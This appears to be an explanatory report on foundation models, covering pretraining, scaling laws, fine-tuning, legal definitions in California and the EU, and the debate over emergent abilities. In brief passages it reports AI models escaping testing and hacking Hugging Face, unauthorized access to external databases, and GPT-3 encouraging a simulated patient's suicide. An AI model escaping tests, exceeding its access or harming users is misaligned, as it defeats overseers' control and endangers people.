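# Foundation models: what the term means, how their abilities come to light, and what would justify trusting them in medicine and law

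## How these models are trained and adapted

A foundation model is an AI model that developers train once, on broad data, and then adapt to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, though researchers have applied the same approach to images, speech and protein sequences. Developers train a language model to predict text and then adapt it to tasks such as summarizing a contract or explaining a blood test, rather than programming it to do each one.

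### Pretraining

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Given the first five words of the sentence "The patient is allergic to penicillin," the model returns a probability for every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually follows. If the model gave "penicillin" a probability of 20%, the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. A probability of 100% would give a loss of zero.

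The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A large model has many billions of them. For each one, the program works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and changes it slightly in that direction. After this adjustment, the model might give "penicillin" 25%, for a loss of 1.39. The figures here are invented, but the procedure is real. A modern model is trained this way on trillions of tokens of text, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026). The average loss over many tokens, called the pretraining loss, is the usual measure of how well this stage is going.

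People don't have to label the text used to train a language model, because the next word is already on the page and serves as the answer. Researchers call this self-supervision. It also works with a word hidden in the middle of a sentence, as in "I like ___ sprouts", which is how Google's BERT model learned. Earlier image-recognition systems needed ImageNet, a collection of millions of hand-labelled pictures, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the cost of such labelling limits how much a model can learn from labelled data. Developers still use judgement in choosing text for self-supervised training, and they filter out boilerplate, duplicates and abusive material beforehand.

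Pretraining produces a base model. It has learned a good deal of grammar and fact, because both help it predict text, but it only continues the text it is given. If that text is a legal question, the model may well produce another legal question, since lists of questions are common on the web.

### Scale

"Scale" refers to the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the number of computing operations used in training. The number of operations can be roughly estimated from the other two. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Training a model of 7 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations.

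Kaplan and colleagues trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss fell smoothly as any one of the three quantities grew, provided the other two did not hold it back. With enough data, the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters followed a power law:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. For example, going from 750 million to 1.5 billion parameters lowers the loss from about 2.43 to 2.30, so the probability the model typically gives to the right token rises from about 9% to 10%. The constants depend on the text and on how the researchers cut it into tokens, so the shape of the curve matters more than the numbers.

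By the corresponding formula for computation, ten times as many operations lower the loss by only about 11%. The curve also has to flatten somewhere, because no model can predict every word of a text that its writer could have continued in several ways. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, therefore writes the law as L = L∞ + AC^(−α), where *C* is the scale and L∞ is the loss that remains however large *C* becomes. These formulas describe average error on text, and researchers disagree about whether particular abilities, such as arithmetic, improve just as smoothly.

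### Ways of adapting a model

The simplest way to adapt a model is to give it a written instruction, called a prompt. *SaulLM-7B* (Colombo, Pires and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a set of legal test questions. The prompt cites the US Telemarketing Sales Rule, describes what a seller told a customer, asks whether the seller broke the rule, and tells the model to output only "Yes" or "No".

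An older version of the same prompt contained four solved cases before the new one. In the first, a firm quotes $10 for a frisbee that costs $12, and the answer is "Yes". Prompting with examples changes none of the model's parameters. The examples are more text for the model to continue, and the most likely continuation is an answer of the same kind. Users could adapt GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to new tasks by prompt alone. Its developers had neither specifically trained for this ability nor anticipated it. Examples do not always help, though. Colombo and colleagues removed the solved cases because they found that the examples distracted models of around 7 billion parameters.

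Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and continue training the model on them with the same loss as before, which makes it more likely to produce similar answers. This is how a base model learns to respond to a question instead of extending it. Fine-tuning usually takes minutes to hours, whereas pretraining a large commercial model can take months. Continued pretraining is a more intensive method that returns to plain next-word prediction, but on text from one field. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) describes a Chinese legal model trained this way on 200 gigabytes of text, only 20% of which was legal. The rest was general text, included to keep the model from losing its general abilities.

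Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores for the answers it produces, so it doesn't need example answers. The scores can be based on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer. Its predictions then serve as scores. When an answer is clearly right or wrong, a program can score it.

In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) used two kinds of automatic score to train medical models. For multiple-choice questions, a program checked whether the chosen letter matched the answer key. For open questions, another language model checked the answer against a list of clinical points it should cover. The model being trained generates eight answers to each question, and each answer's score is compared with the group's average. If two of the eight are right, training makes those two more likely and the other six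 less likely. If all eight are wrong, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing, which is an obstacle for a weak model in an unfamiliar field. Chen and colleagues addressed this by adding an answer from a stronger model, then dropping it once the weaker model's best answer scored just as high.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents relevant to the question, such as statutes or treatment guidelines, and adds them to the prompt for the model to answer from. The model itself does not change. This approach is attractive in law and medicine because the documents can be newer than the training data and a reader can check them. However, *EvidenceRL* (2026), a study of medical and legal question answering, found that retrieval could affect the answer but rarely changed how the model reasoned.

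### From one model to a legal and a clinical assistant

Researchers have adapted Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for both medicine and law. For the legal version, SaulLM-7B, Colombo and colleagues gathered 94 billion tokens of court opinions, company filings, statutes, patents and hearing transcripts, mostly in English. Removing duplicated and garbled text cut this to 30 billion. They continued pretraining on that text, mixing in about 2% of general material from sources such as Wikipedia so that the model would retain more of what it had already learned. They also added some existing collections of instructions with answers. Even before fine-tuning, the resulting model did better than Mistral 7B on a set of legal tasks.

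They then fine-tuned it on general instructions and on conversations about legal documents. An existing instruction-tuned version of Mistral generated these conversations from labelled texts, such as an online post by someone who had lost a job, with the label "employment". The team also tried training it further on human preferences, saw no meaningful improvement, and left that step out.

The clinical version required much less training. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) started from a version of Mistral 7B that its developers had already fine-tuned for general conversation, and applied reinforcement learning with only 2,000 medical prompts. These included patients' questions about symptoms, US licensing exam questions and requests to explain how the body works. The source dataset also contained worked explanations,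 but the researchers withheld them, so the model had to write every explanation itself. Because this training included no medical textbooks or reference answers, most of the assistant's medical knowledge presumably came from Mistral's earlier training on the web.

Both projects used small models and fairly simple training methods. More recent projects tend to combine the methods in sequence. The models in *LegalOne* (2026) were trained on a large amount of legal text, then fine-tuned on worked legal reasoning, then put through several rounds of reinforcement learning.

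### Sampling and benchmarks

However it was trained, a language model outputs probabilities for the next token, and a separate step turns them into text. That step usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. If "penicillin" has a 25% chance, the step will pick something else three times in four on average. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the step favours the most likely tokens, and at zero it always picks the top one. Most chatbots run above zero, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers, and one early difference can change the rest of the reply. Small changes to the prompt's wording can also change the answer.

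One good answer shows that a model can produce it, but not that it will do so reliably. A single failure also does not show that the model lacks an ability. Li and Liu (2026) note in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that some behaviours are so rare that they appear only when researchers sample many times.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. In *LegalBench*, Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) started a benchmark for legal reasoning with 44 tasks and asked lawyers and computer scientists to contribute more. In medicine, Medbullets consists of multiple-choice clinical questions, while HealthBench scores open-ended answers against criteria that physicians wrote.

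A benchmark's scoring rule can matter as much as its questions. Colombo and colleagues noticed that some LegalBench tasks were scored only on the first word of the output, which had to be "Yes" or "No", so a model that gave the correct answer in a full sentence scored nothing. They rewrote the prompts, which made the benchmark a better test of law by reducing the effect of formatting on scores.

The medical results of Chen and colleagues need the same careful reading. They started with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training on 20,000 examples raised its score from 22.1 to 67.2 on HealthBench and from 30.7 to 65.2 on Medbullets. In a smaller trial, the same method raised the score of a related 4-billion-parameter model from 41.8 to 67.4 on LawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark. But a base model is a poor baseline because it hasn't been trained to answer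 questions. Alibaba's own finished version, Qwen3-8B, scored 45.9 on HealthBench and 56.6 on Medbullets, so the gain from specializing in medicine is much smaller than the gain over the base model. The training also rewarded answers using a checklist procedure modelled on HealthBench's, so some of the improvement on that benchmark may be skill at satisfying checklists.

| Model | HealthBench | Medbullets | MedXpertQA |
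|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 22.1 | 30.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9 | 56.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after medical training | 67.2 | 65.2 | 25.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-3-27B | 70.1 | 87.3 | 48.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.8 | 88.9 | 64.4 |

Chen and colleagues report that their largest medical model, HuatuoGPT-3-27B, beats OpenAI's far more general GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench but trails it by 16 points on MedXpertQA, a harder multiple-choice test, so which model is better at medicine depends on the benchmark. They describe their models as research prototypes that should not be used clinically without rigorous validation by medical professionals.

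### Where things stand in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the model was built on OpenAI's largest training run up to then, with more than 100,000 specialized processors at a site in Texas. The leading models can now operate computers, browse the web, write and run software, and solve research-level mathematics problems. Astra set records in all of these areas at its release, including on FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard mathematics benchmark, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*. Several general-purpose models score close to 90% on the Medbullets questions without any special medical training by the testers.

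Use has spread just as fast. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to OpenAI figures reported by Bloomberg and relayed by DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). OpenAI says in *the work now within reach* that it has 2.5 million business customers. In the United States, about half of adults said in February 2026 that they use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, though Pew Research Center notes in *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) that the survey question changed in between.

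At that scale of use, some people will ask these models about their health or legal rights. Whether they should act on the answers depends on what the models are, what they can do, and when people can rely on them.

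## What the term "foundation model" means

Bommasani and colleagues define a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that developers can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks, the jobs it ends up doing in practice. Their examples in 2021 were BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP, which was trained on pictures from the internet paired with text. The definition sets no minimum size, amount of data or number of tasks, so borderline cases depend on how one reads phrases such as "broad data", "at scale" and "wide range".

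"Broad data" is the loosest part of the definition. Text gathered from across the web is broad, and one laboratory's blood-test results are not, but the paper gives no way to measure anything in between. It also counts models trained only on protein sequences as foundation models. So "broad" can't mean covering many subjects, and a model may qualify if its data cover most of one large field.

The words "generally using self-supervision" describe the usual method but don't require it, so some older work is hard to exclude. Malik recalls in *Response on "Foundation Models"* that his computer vision group at Berkeley pretrained a network on ImageNet images in 2014 and then fine-tuned it to detect objects. Read literally, the definition might include that network, but Bommasani and colleagues date the era of foundation models from about the end of 2018, around the arrival of BERT. Before 2019,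 they write, self-supervised language modelling was one branch of language research, and afterwards most of the field built on it. The term therefore refers to a change in how researchers worked as well as a type of model.

"Can be adapted" means only that adaptation must be possible, so a model that its developer never releases still counts. Prompting is a form of adaptation too. But developers can fine-tune almost any neural network for something, so the phrase excludes little unless "wide range" sets a real limit. An engineer who retrains a spam filter to catch phishing emails has only adapted it to a similar task. Mistral 7B, which became both a legal and a clinical assistant, fits the definition much better. The authors don't say how many tasks, or how different, would be enough.

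### Why "foundation"

In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang describe several weeks of debate at their Stanford center over what to call these models, ending in a tournament among candidates that included "inframodel", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model". They thought "large language model" was too narrow, because researchers were training similar models on images, speech and molecules. They thought "pretrained model" implied that everything noteworthy happened after pretraining. "General-purpose model" conveyed that the models had many uses, but not that they were unfinished and still had to be adapted.

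Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" because a foundation is laid first and is of little use until something is built on it. They also wanted to suggest the care that goes into making a building safe. They did not intend the word as praise, and wrote of the models that existed in 2021 that "we cannot characterize whether the foundation is trustworthy or not." They avoided "foundational" because a foundational model sounds like a source of first principles, whereas people do speak of shaky foundations.

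Several neighbouring terms overlap with this one:

- A **base model** has had only its pretraining. Qwen3-8B-Base is one and the finished Qwen3-8B is not, but both fit the definition of a foundation model.
- A **large language model** is a foundation model trained mainly on text. All large language models are foundation models, on Bommasani and Liang's account, but a protein model is a foundation model without being a language model.
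- **General-purpose AI** describes what a model or product can do, whatever its training. European law uses this term.
- A **frontier model** is one of the most capable at a given time. Mistral 7B is a foundation model and nowhere near the frontier. A model also leaves the frontier when better ones overtake it, unless a law fixes the boundary at a number.

### One model under many products

Bommasani and colleagues sum up the importance of these models in two words, emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that training produces behaviour nobody explicitly built. Homogenization means that the same few things are reused across many applications. In their account, machine learning first spread a small set of learning algorithms across different problems, and deep learning then did the same with network designs. With foundation models, developers began to share the trained model itself.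 By 2021 almost all the best language systems were adaptations of a handful of models such as BERT and T5.

Because many products are built on the same model, a team that reduces a bias or closes a security hole in it can improve many of them at once. Fields with little data of their own, including much of law and medicine, can also use what a model learned from other fields' data.

It also creates a single point of failure. Suppose pretraining had left Mistral 7B prone to misreading double negatives. The legal assistant and the clinical assistant built on it would probably both start with that fault, although their developers, users and test questions have almost nothing in common. Bommasani and colleagues write that adapted models inherit such flaws "blindly". That is a little too strong, because further training can repair a fault, though it can also hide one. Later corrections to the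 original model don't always reach the models built on it. A company that uses a model over the internet gets the provider's next version, sometimes without asking for it. But SaulLM-7B is a separate copy, so a correction to Mistral's original would not reach it until somebody repeated the legal training.

Homogenization also weakens second opinions. If two diagnostic tools from different companies give the same diagnosis, a doctor may take that as confirmation, but it is weaker evidence when both tools are built on the same model. How much weaker depends on how often their errors coincide, which researchers can measure.

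### The objections of 2021

The name drew criticism at once. Marcus and Davis, in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, argued that the Stanford group had relabelled an existing method. Engineers had been training large networks and fine-tuning them for particular jobs since at least 2018. Bommasani and colleagues had already written that the technology was not new, but they thought the models' role was new and deserved a name.

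Marcus and Davis's more serious complaint was that these models were too unreliable to serve as a foundation for AI, although they thought the models worth pursuing and expected them to matter commercially for some time. They compared the models with operating systems, which store and retrieve files with nearly perfect reliability, so programmers can build word processors on them. GPT-3 was far less reliable. When they gave it a story in which a thirsty person with a cold pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 continued that the person drinks it and dies. BERT completed "A robin is a" with "bird", and gave the same answer for "A robin is not a". When another group tried GPT-3 as a medical adviser, it encouraged a simulated patient's suicide. Marcus and Davis thought a real foundation would need, among other things, a running record of the state of the world, reusable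 knowledge, common sense and some ability to reason about human values. They also asked why anyone would choose such a grand name while admitting that they didn't understand the quality of the foundation.

Bommasani and Liang replied that foundations are not good by default and that the existing ones were shaky "in significant ways". They argued that the name makes criticism more urgent, because a defect matters more in something others build on. They also denied claiming that these models were the foundation of AI as a whole.

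Much of what Marcus and Davis said about the abilities of foundation models no longer holds. They called the models "lousy at arithmetic" and wrote that they had no natural way to work with databases. The leading models of 2026 solve research-level mathematics problems and operate computers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, lists unauthorized access to external databases among documented incidents involving recent models. Marcus and Davis also judged the practical impact of foundation models modest outside a few uses such as translation and web search, which is hard to maintain now that ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users.

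The comparison with an operating system has held up better. Unlike an operating system, which returns the same file every time, a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions. People have still built a great deal on these models, often by adding checks around them, so building on them evidently didn't require near-perfect reliability. Tools that patients or defendants depend on may require it, and the models' success at mathematics doesn't settle whether they do.

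Malik objected for a different reason. He liked the method, which his own group had helped to pioneer, but he doubted that language models could serve as a template for AI research in general. He holds that intelligence develops through perceiving and acting in a physical world, as it does in a baby, and language models had no such contact. He called them "castles in the air", though "quite useful" ones. He also worried that researchers put too much into whatever approach is currently most successful, and he wanted universities to keep pursuing others.

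In reply, Bommasani and Liang pointed to models that learn from more than text. CLIP links pictures to words, MERLOT learned from YouTube videos with transcribed speech, and PIGLeT joined a language model to a neural model of how physical objects behave. These examples address the part of the objection about perception better than the part about action, since a model trained on videos still doesn't handle objects.

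Malik also wrote that language models had shown their power only in "narrow" settings, which is no longer true. Models that have never handled an object now do well in mathematics, programming and written medical exams, so physical experience is not necessary for broad competence at tasks involving only text and symbols. The objection is stronger for physical work. A model may have been trained on every published description of a tender abdomen, but someone still has to examine the patient and describe the findings.

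### What the law counts as one

California and the European Union have both written versions of the idea into law, and both changed it in the process.

California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks, according to the statutory text published by Counsel Stack. Unlike the Stanford definition, this one does not mention self-supervision, and it depends partly on what the developer intended.

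The law's duties don't cover most foundation models, however. They apply to developers of "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed an earlier draft to address opponents' concerns. They excluded foundation models below the computing threshold and raised the annual revenue threshold for "large" developers, who have the heaviest duties, from $100 million to $500 million.

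The law is also aimed at catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. A model that gave thousands of patients bad advice one at a time would fall outside that definition.

The EU's AI Act, whose wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), uses the term "general-purpose AI model". Such a model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for integration into a variety of other systems. The Act mentions self-supervised training on a large amount of data only as an example. Its definition is more about what a model can already do than the Stanford definition, which is about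 what developers can turn a model into. A raw base model that answers a legal question with more legal questions is clearly a foundation model, but its competence is debatable.

Because "significant generality" is hard to measure, the European Commission's guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, and a model may lack generality despite meeting this test or be general enough despite falling below the threshold. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act itself presumes that a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models and that it therefore poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a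 model below 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk.

The rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues, six operations per parameter for each token, shows roughly how large these models are. The figures in the last column below are based on an assumed 17 trillion pretraining tokens and exclude later training.

| Training operations | Source of the threshold | Consequence of exceeding it | Approximate parameters |
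|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU guidelines | Normally a general-purpose AI model, if it produces the listed outputs | 1 billion |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk | 100 billion |
| 10²⁶ | California SB 53 | Frontier model | 1 trillion |

The EU's rules also deal with homogenization, though not by that name. The Act defines systemic risk partly by whether harm can spread "at scale across the value chain", and it requires the provider of a general-purpose model to tell downstream developers about the model's capabilities and limits. Developers who modify a model become providers themselves only if they use more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²³ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²². The continued pretraining of SaulLM-7B took about 1.3 × 10²¹, far below that. Most makers of specialized legal and medical models therefore don't have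 the duties of a model provider, though the Act may give them other duties if their product counts as a high-risk system.

The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act, published on EUR-Lex, changed the definition of a "safety component" and added two categories of company size, but left the definition of a general-purpose AI model and the 10²⁵ presumption unchanged. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the 10²⁵ threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on model providers, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

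California's first review of its definitions is due by January 1, 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page still gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations. The department must make recommendations every year, favouring definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A count of operations is simple and can be applied before training, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because the developer holds the records. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that only the Legislature can adopt a change. OpenAI had opposed the law, but it asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026 after its own models escaped testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. New York and Illinois have adopted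 similar frameworks, so California's choices may spread.

### Hard cases

A large model that turns recorded speech into text could be trained on very broad data, with thousands of voices, accents and subjects, and Bommasani and Liang name speech among the areas where foundation models exist. It can reasonably be called a foundation model if developers can also adapt it to identify speakers or detect signs of illness in a voice, but the case for using the term is weak if the model only transcribes, however much data it was trained on. The model would meet the EU's numerical test once its training passed 10²³ operations, because its output is language, but it would probably fall under the exception for models without significant generality. It would also have trouble meeting California's condition about generality of output.

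A model trained only on patient records is harder to classify. Hospital records contain notes, test results, scans and prescriptions, and developers could adapt one model to predict readmissions, suggest diagnosis codes and draft discharge letters. Researchers might reasonably call this a medical foundation model because its range is wide for medicine, though narrow compared with uses in all fields. The Stanford definition doesn't specify whether to judge range within one field or across all of them. The EU's wording leans towards all fields, and the model would probably fall below the EU's numerical threshold too, since a billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion tokens of records to reach it. A hospital learns little from the label here, because a model trained on one region's records may fail on another region's patients whether or not it counts as a foundation model.

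The Stanford paper explicitly includes protein models among foundation models. A protein model learns by predicting parts of amino-acid sequences, much as a language model learns from words, and biologists can then adapt it to predict a protein's shape or the effect of a mutation. The legal definitions fit these models poorly. Protein sequences are not among the outputs in the Commission's numerical test, and California would treat a specialized model as a frontier model only if it passed 10²⁶ operations and showed generality of output. The California law lists help with biological weapons as one of the dangers, yet a specialized biology model could plausibly provide such help without being a frontier model.

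The last case is the finished chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, which people can use as it is. ChatGPT is a system that contains a model along with instructions, tools and an interface, and the EU Act has a separate term for such products, "general-purpose AI system". The model inside has had a great deal of post-training, so it is no longer a base model, but it can still be a foundation model. Bommasani and colleagues described foundation models as incomplete as part of their argument for the name, but their definition requires only that developers can adapt the model. Developers do adapt finished models. For example, the clinical assistant made from Mistral 7B started from a version already tuned for conversation.

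The distinction between model and product matters for judging safety. Bommasani and colleagues observe that the effects of a specific system with specific users are easier to reason about than those of a model that others could adapt to many unforeseen uses. A hospital can test its assistant on the kinds of patients its doctors see, but the developer of the underlying model doesn't know all the uses it would need to test.

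## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

The formulas of Kaplan and colleagues let a developer estimate a large model's pretraining loss before training it, but they do not show whether the model will be able to add four-digit numbers or pass a law exam. In the early 2020s, researchers noticed several abilities that large models had and small models seemed to lack altogether. They called these abilities emergent, and they have argued ever since about whether the abilities appear suddenly.

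### Three meanings of emergence

Bommasani and colleagues used "emergent" broadly, for behaviour that nobody explicitly built. In that sense, almost everything a chatbot does is emergent, even if the ability developed slowly. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found other researchers using the word in much the same way for skills such as legal reasoning and drawing analogies.

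*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses the word more narrowly, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. Most of the argument is about this sense. Suddenness, unpredictability and something new happening inside the model are separate things, though readers often take "emergent" to mean all three. A sudden change can be predictable, and a score can jump without any comparable change inside the model.

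Krakauer and colleagues want a stricter standard, taken from the study of complex systems. In one of their examples, a physicist could in principle describe a fluid by tracking every molecule, but a few quantities such as pressure and total mass predict its behaviour with far less work. In their view, a system has emergent properties when its parts become organized in a way that makes a new, shorter description possible. A language model's ability would qualify only if researchers found compact internal variables that explain it. Neither a high test score nor a sudden rise in scores would be enough. A program with one part missing may do nothing useful until someone adds that part, and they would not call the improvement emergent.

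Krakauer and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT as a possible case of emergence that had nothing to do with scale. Researchers trained this model only on legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues are unsure whether this counts as emergence, because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to predict legal moves.

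### The evidence for sudden abilities

Wei and colleagues gathered published results for five families of language models, including GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. They present eight tasks in which the prompt included a few solved examples, or in one case only one. On each task, scores stayed near chance as training computation grew, in some cases by several orders of magnitude, and then rose well above chance. The table shows where they placed the rise for some of these abilities.

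| Task | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
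| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

A flat performance curve can be misleading, as results on the Word in Context test show. GPT-3 failed the test even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause. PaLM, which was trained with far more computation, later passed without the design changes they had suggested.

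The arithmetic results look the most dramatic. Krakauer and colleagues quote figures for three-digit addition in which the version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters got 1% of answers right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. But GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so these results can't show how steeply accuracy rose between those sizes.

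Some techniques also worked only in large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, beat ordinary prompting only once training reached around 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, though it helped much larger ones.

Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability needs a fixed number of parameters. PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, beat chance on 14 tasks where the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. Another team soon got instruction fine-tuning to work in a model with 11 billion parameters.

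"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) suggested that further scaling might bring new abilities, and listed chess and hard mathematics among the things models still couldn't do. The leading models have since succeeded at mathematics, but this doesn't show what scale alone would have achieved, because developers have changed much more than size since 2022, including how they use reinforcement learning.

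### The objection that scoring creates the jump

Wei and colleagues saw that a scoring rule could hide gradual progress. On six tasks, small models gave steadily higher probability to the right answer while their scores stayed flat. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed this observation into a general explanation:

1. As models grow, their average loss per token falls smoothly.
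2. A lower loss means a higher probability for the right token, so that probability, *p*, rises smoothly too.
3. Many benchmarks give credit only if every token of the answer is right. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all *L* tokens right is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*^*L*.
4. For long answers, *p*^*L* stays close to zero over most of the range of *p* and then climbs steeply.
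5. A test with few questions can't distinguish a very low score from zero, so small models seem to lack the ability entirely.

Take an answer of ten tokens that counts only if all ten are right:

| Chance that each token is right | Average wrong tokens per answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two errors per answer but barely raises the score, while going from 0.8 to 0.95 removes one and a half and raises it by almost 50 points. A model at 0.5 would probably score zero on a test of 100 such questions, so a tester might well conclude that it couldn't do the task at all.

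Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation because the answer is usually a single letter. The model gets credit if the right option has the highest probability. If there are four options and the three wrong ones are about equally likely, the model gets no credit as the right option's probability rises from 10% to 24%, but gets full credit at 26%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy seemed to jump as the models grew, but when they scored the same outputs by edit distance (the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer), the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length, roughly as the formula predicts.

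Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many claims of emergence came. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading, though these are also very common ways to score the tasks. When they rescored LaMDA on some of the multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures the error in a model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps on purpose. In one experiment, small networks got steadily better at reconstructing images, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff.

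Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is only an approximation, since errors are not really independent. At a per-token accuracy of 0.95, the share of ten-token answers that are entirely right could be anywhere from 50%, if no answer contains more than one error, to 95%, if the errors all fall in the same answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also write that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that their argument applies to some of the claimed ones.

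A smooth curve is evidence against a sudden jump only if it measures the ability in question, and edit distance can measure that ability poorly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724, for which an answer of 2724 is only one edit away but wrong by 7,000. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), edit distance on a word-unscrambling task hardly separated easy questions from hard ones and correlated poorly with getting the word right.

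### Thresholds in pretraining loss

If scoring rules alone explained the jumps, the jumps should disappear under any sensible continuous measure. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some that remained. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted test performance against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

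On eight of the twelve benchmarks, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a collection of Chinese exams), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of mathematical word problems).

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability the model gave the right option, and found the same threshold. The Brier score improved before that threshold, but they argue that this reflects no knowledge of the questions. On four-option questions, a model that is always certain of option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75, although it knows just as little. The trained models did better than 0.75 only after passing the threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that the same problem affected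 the rescoring of LaMDA, where by their estimate only the largest model beat guessing.

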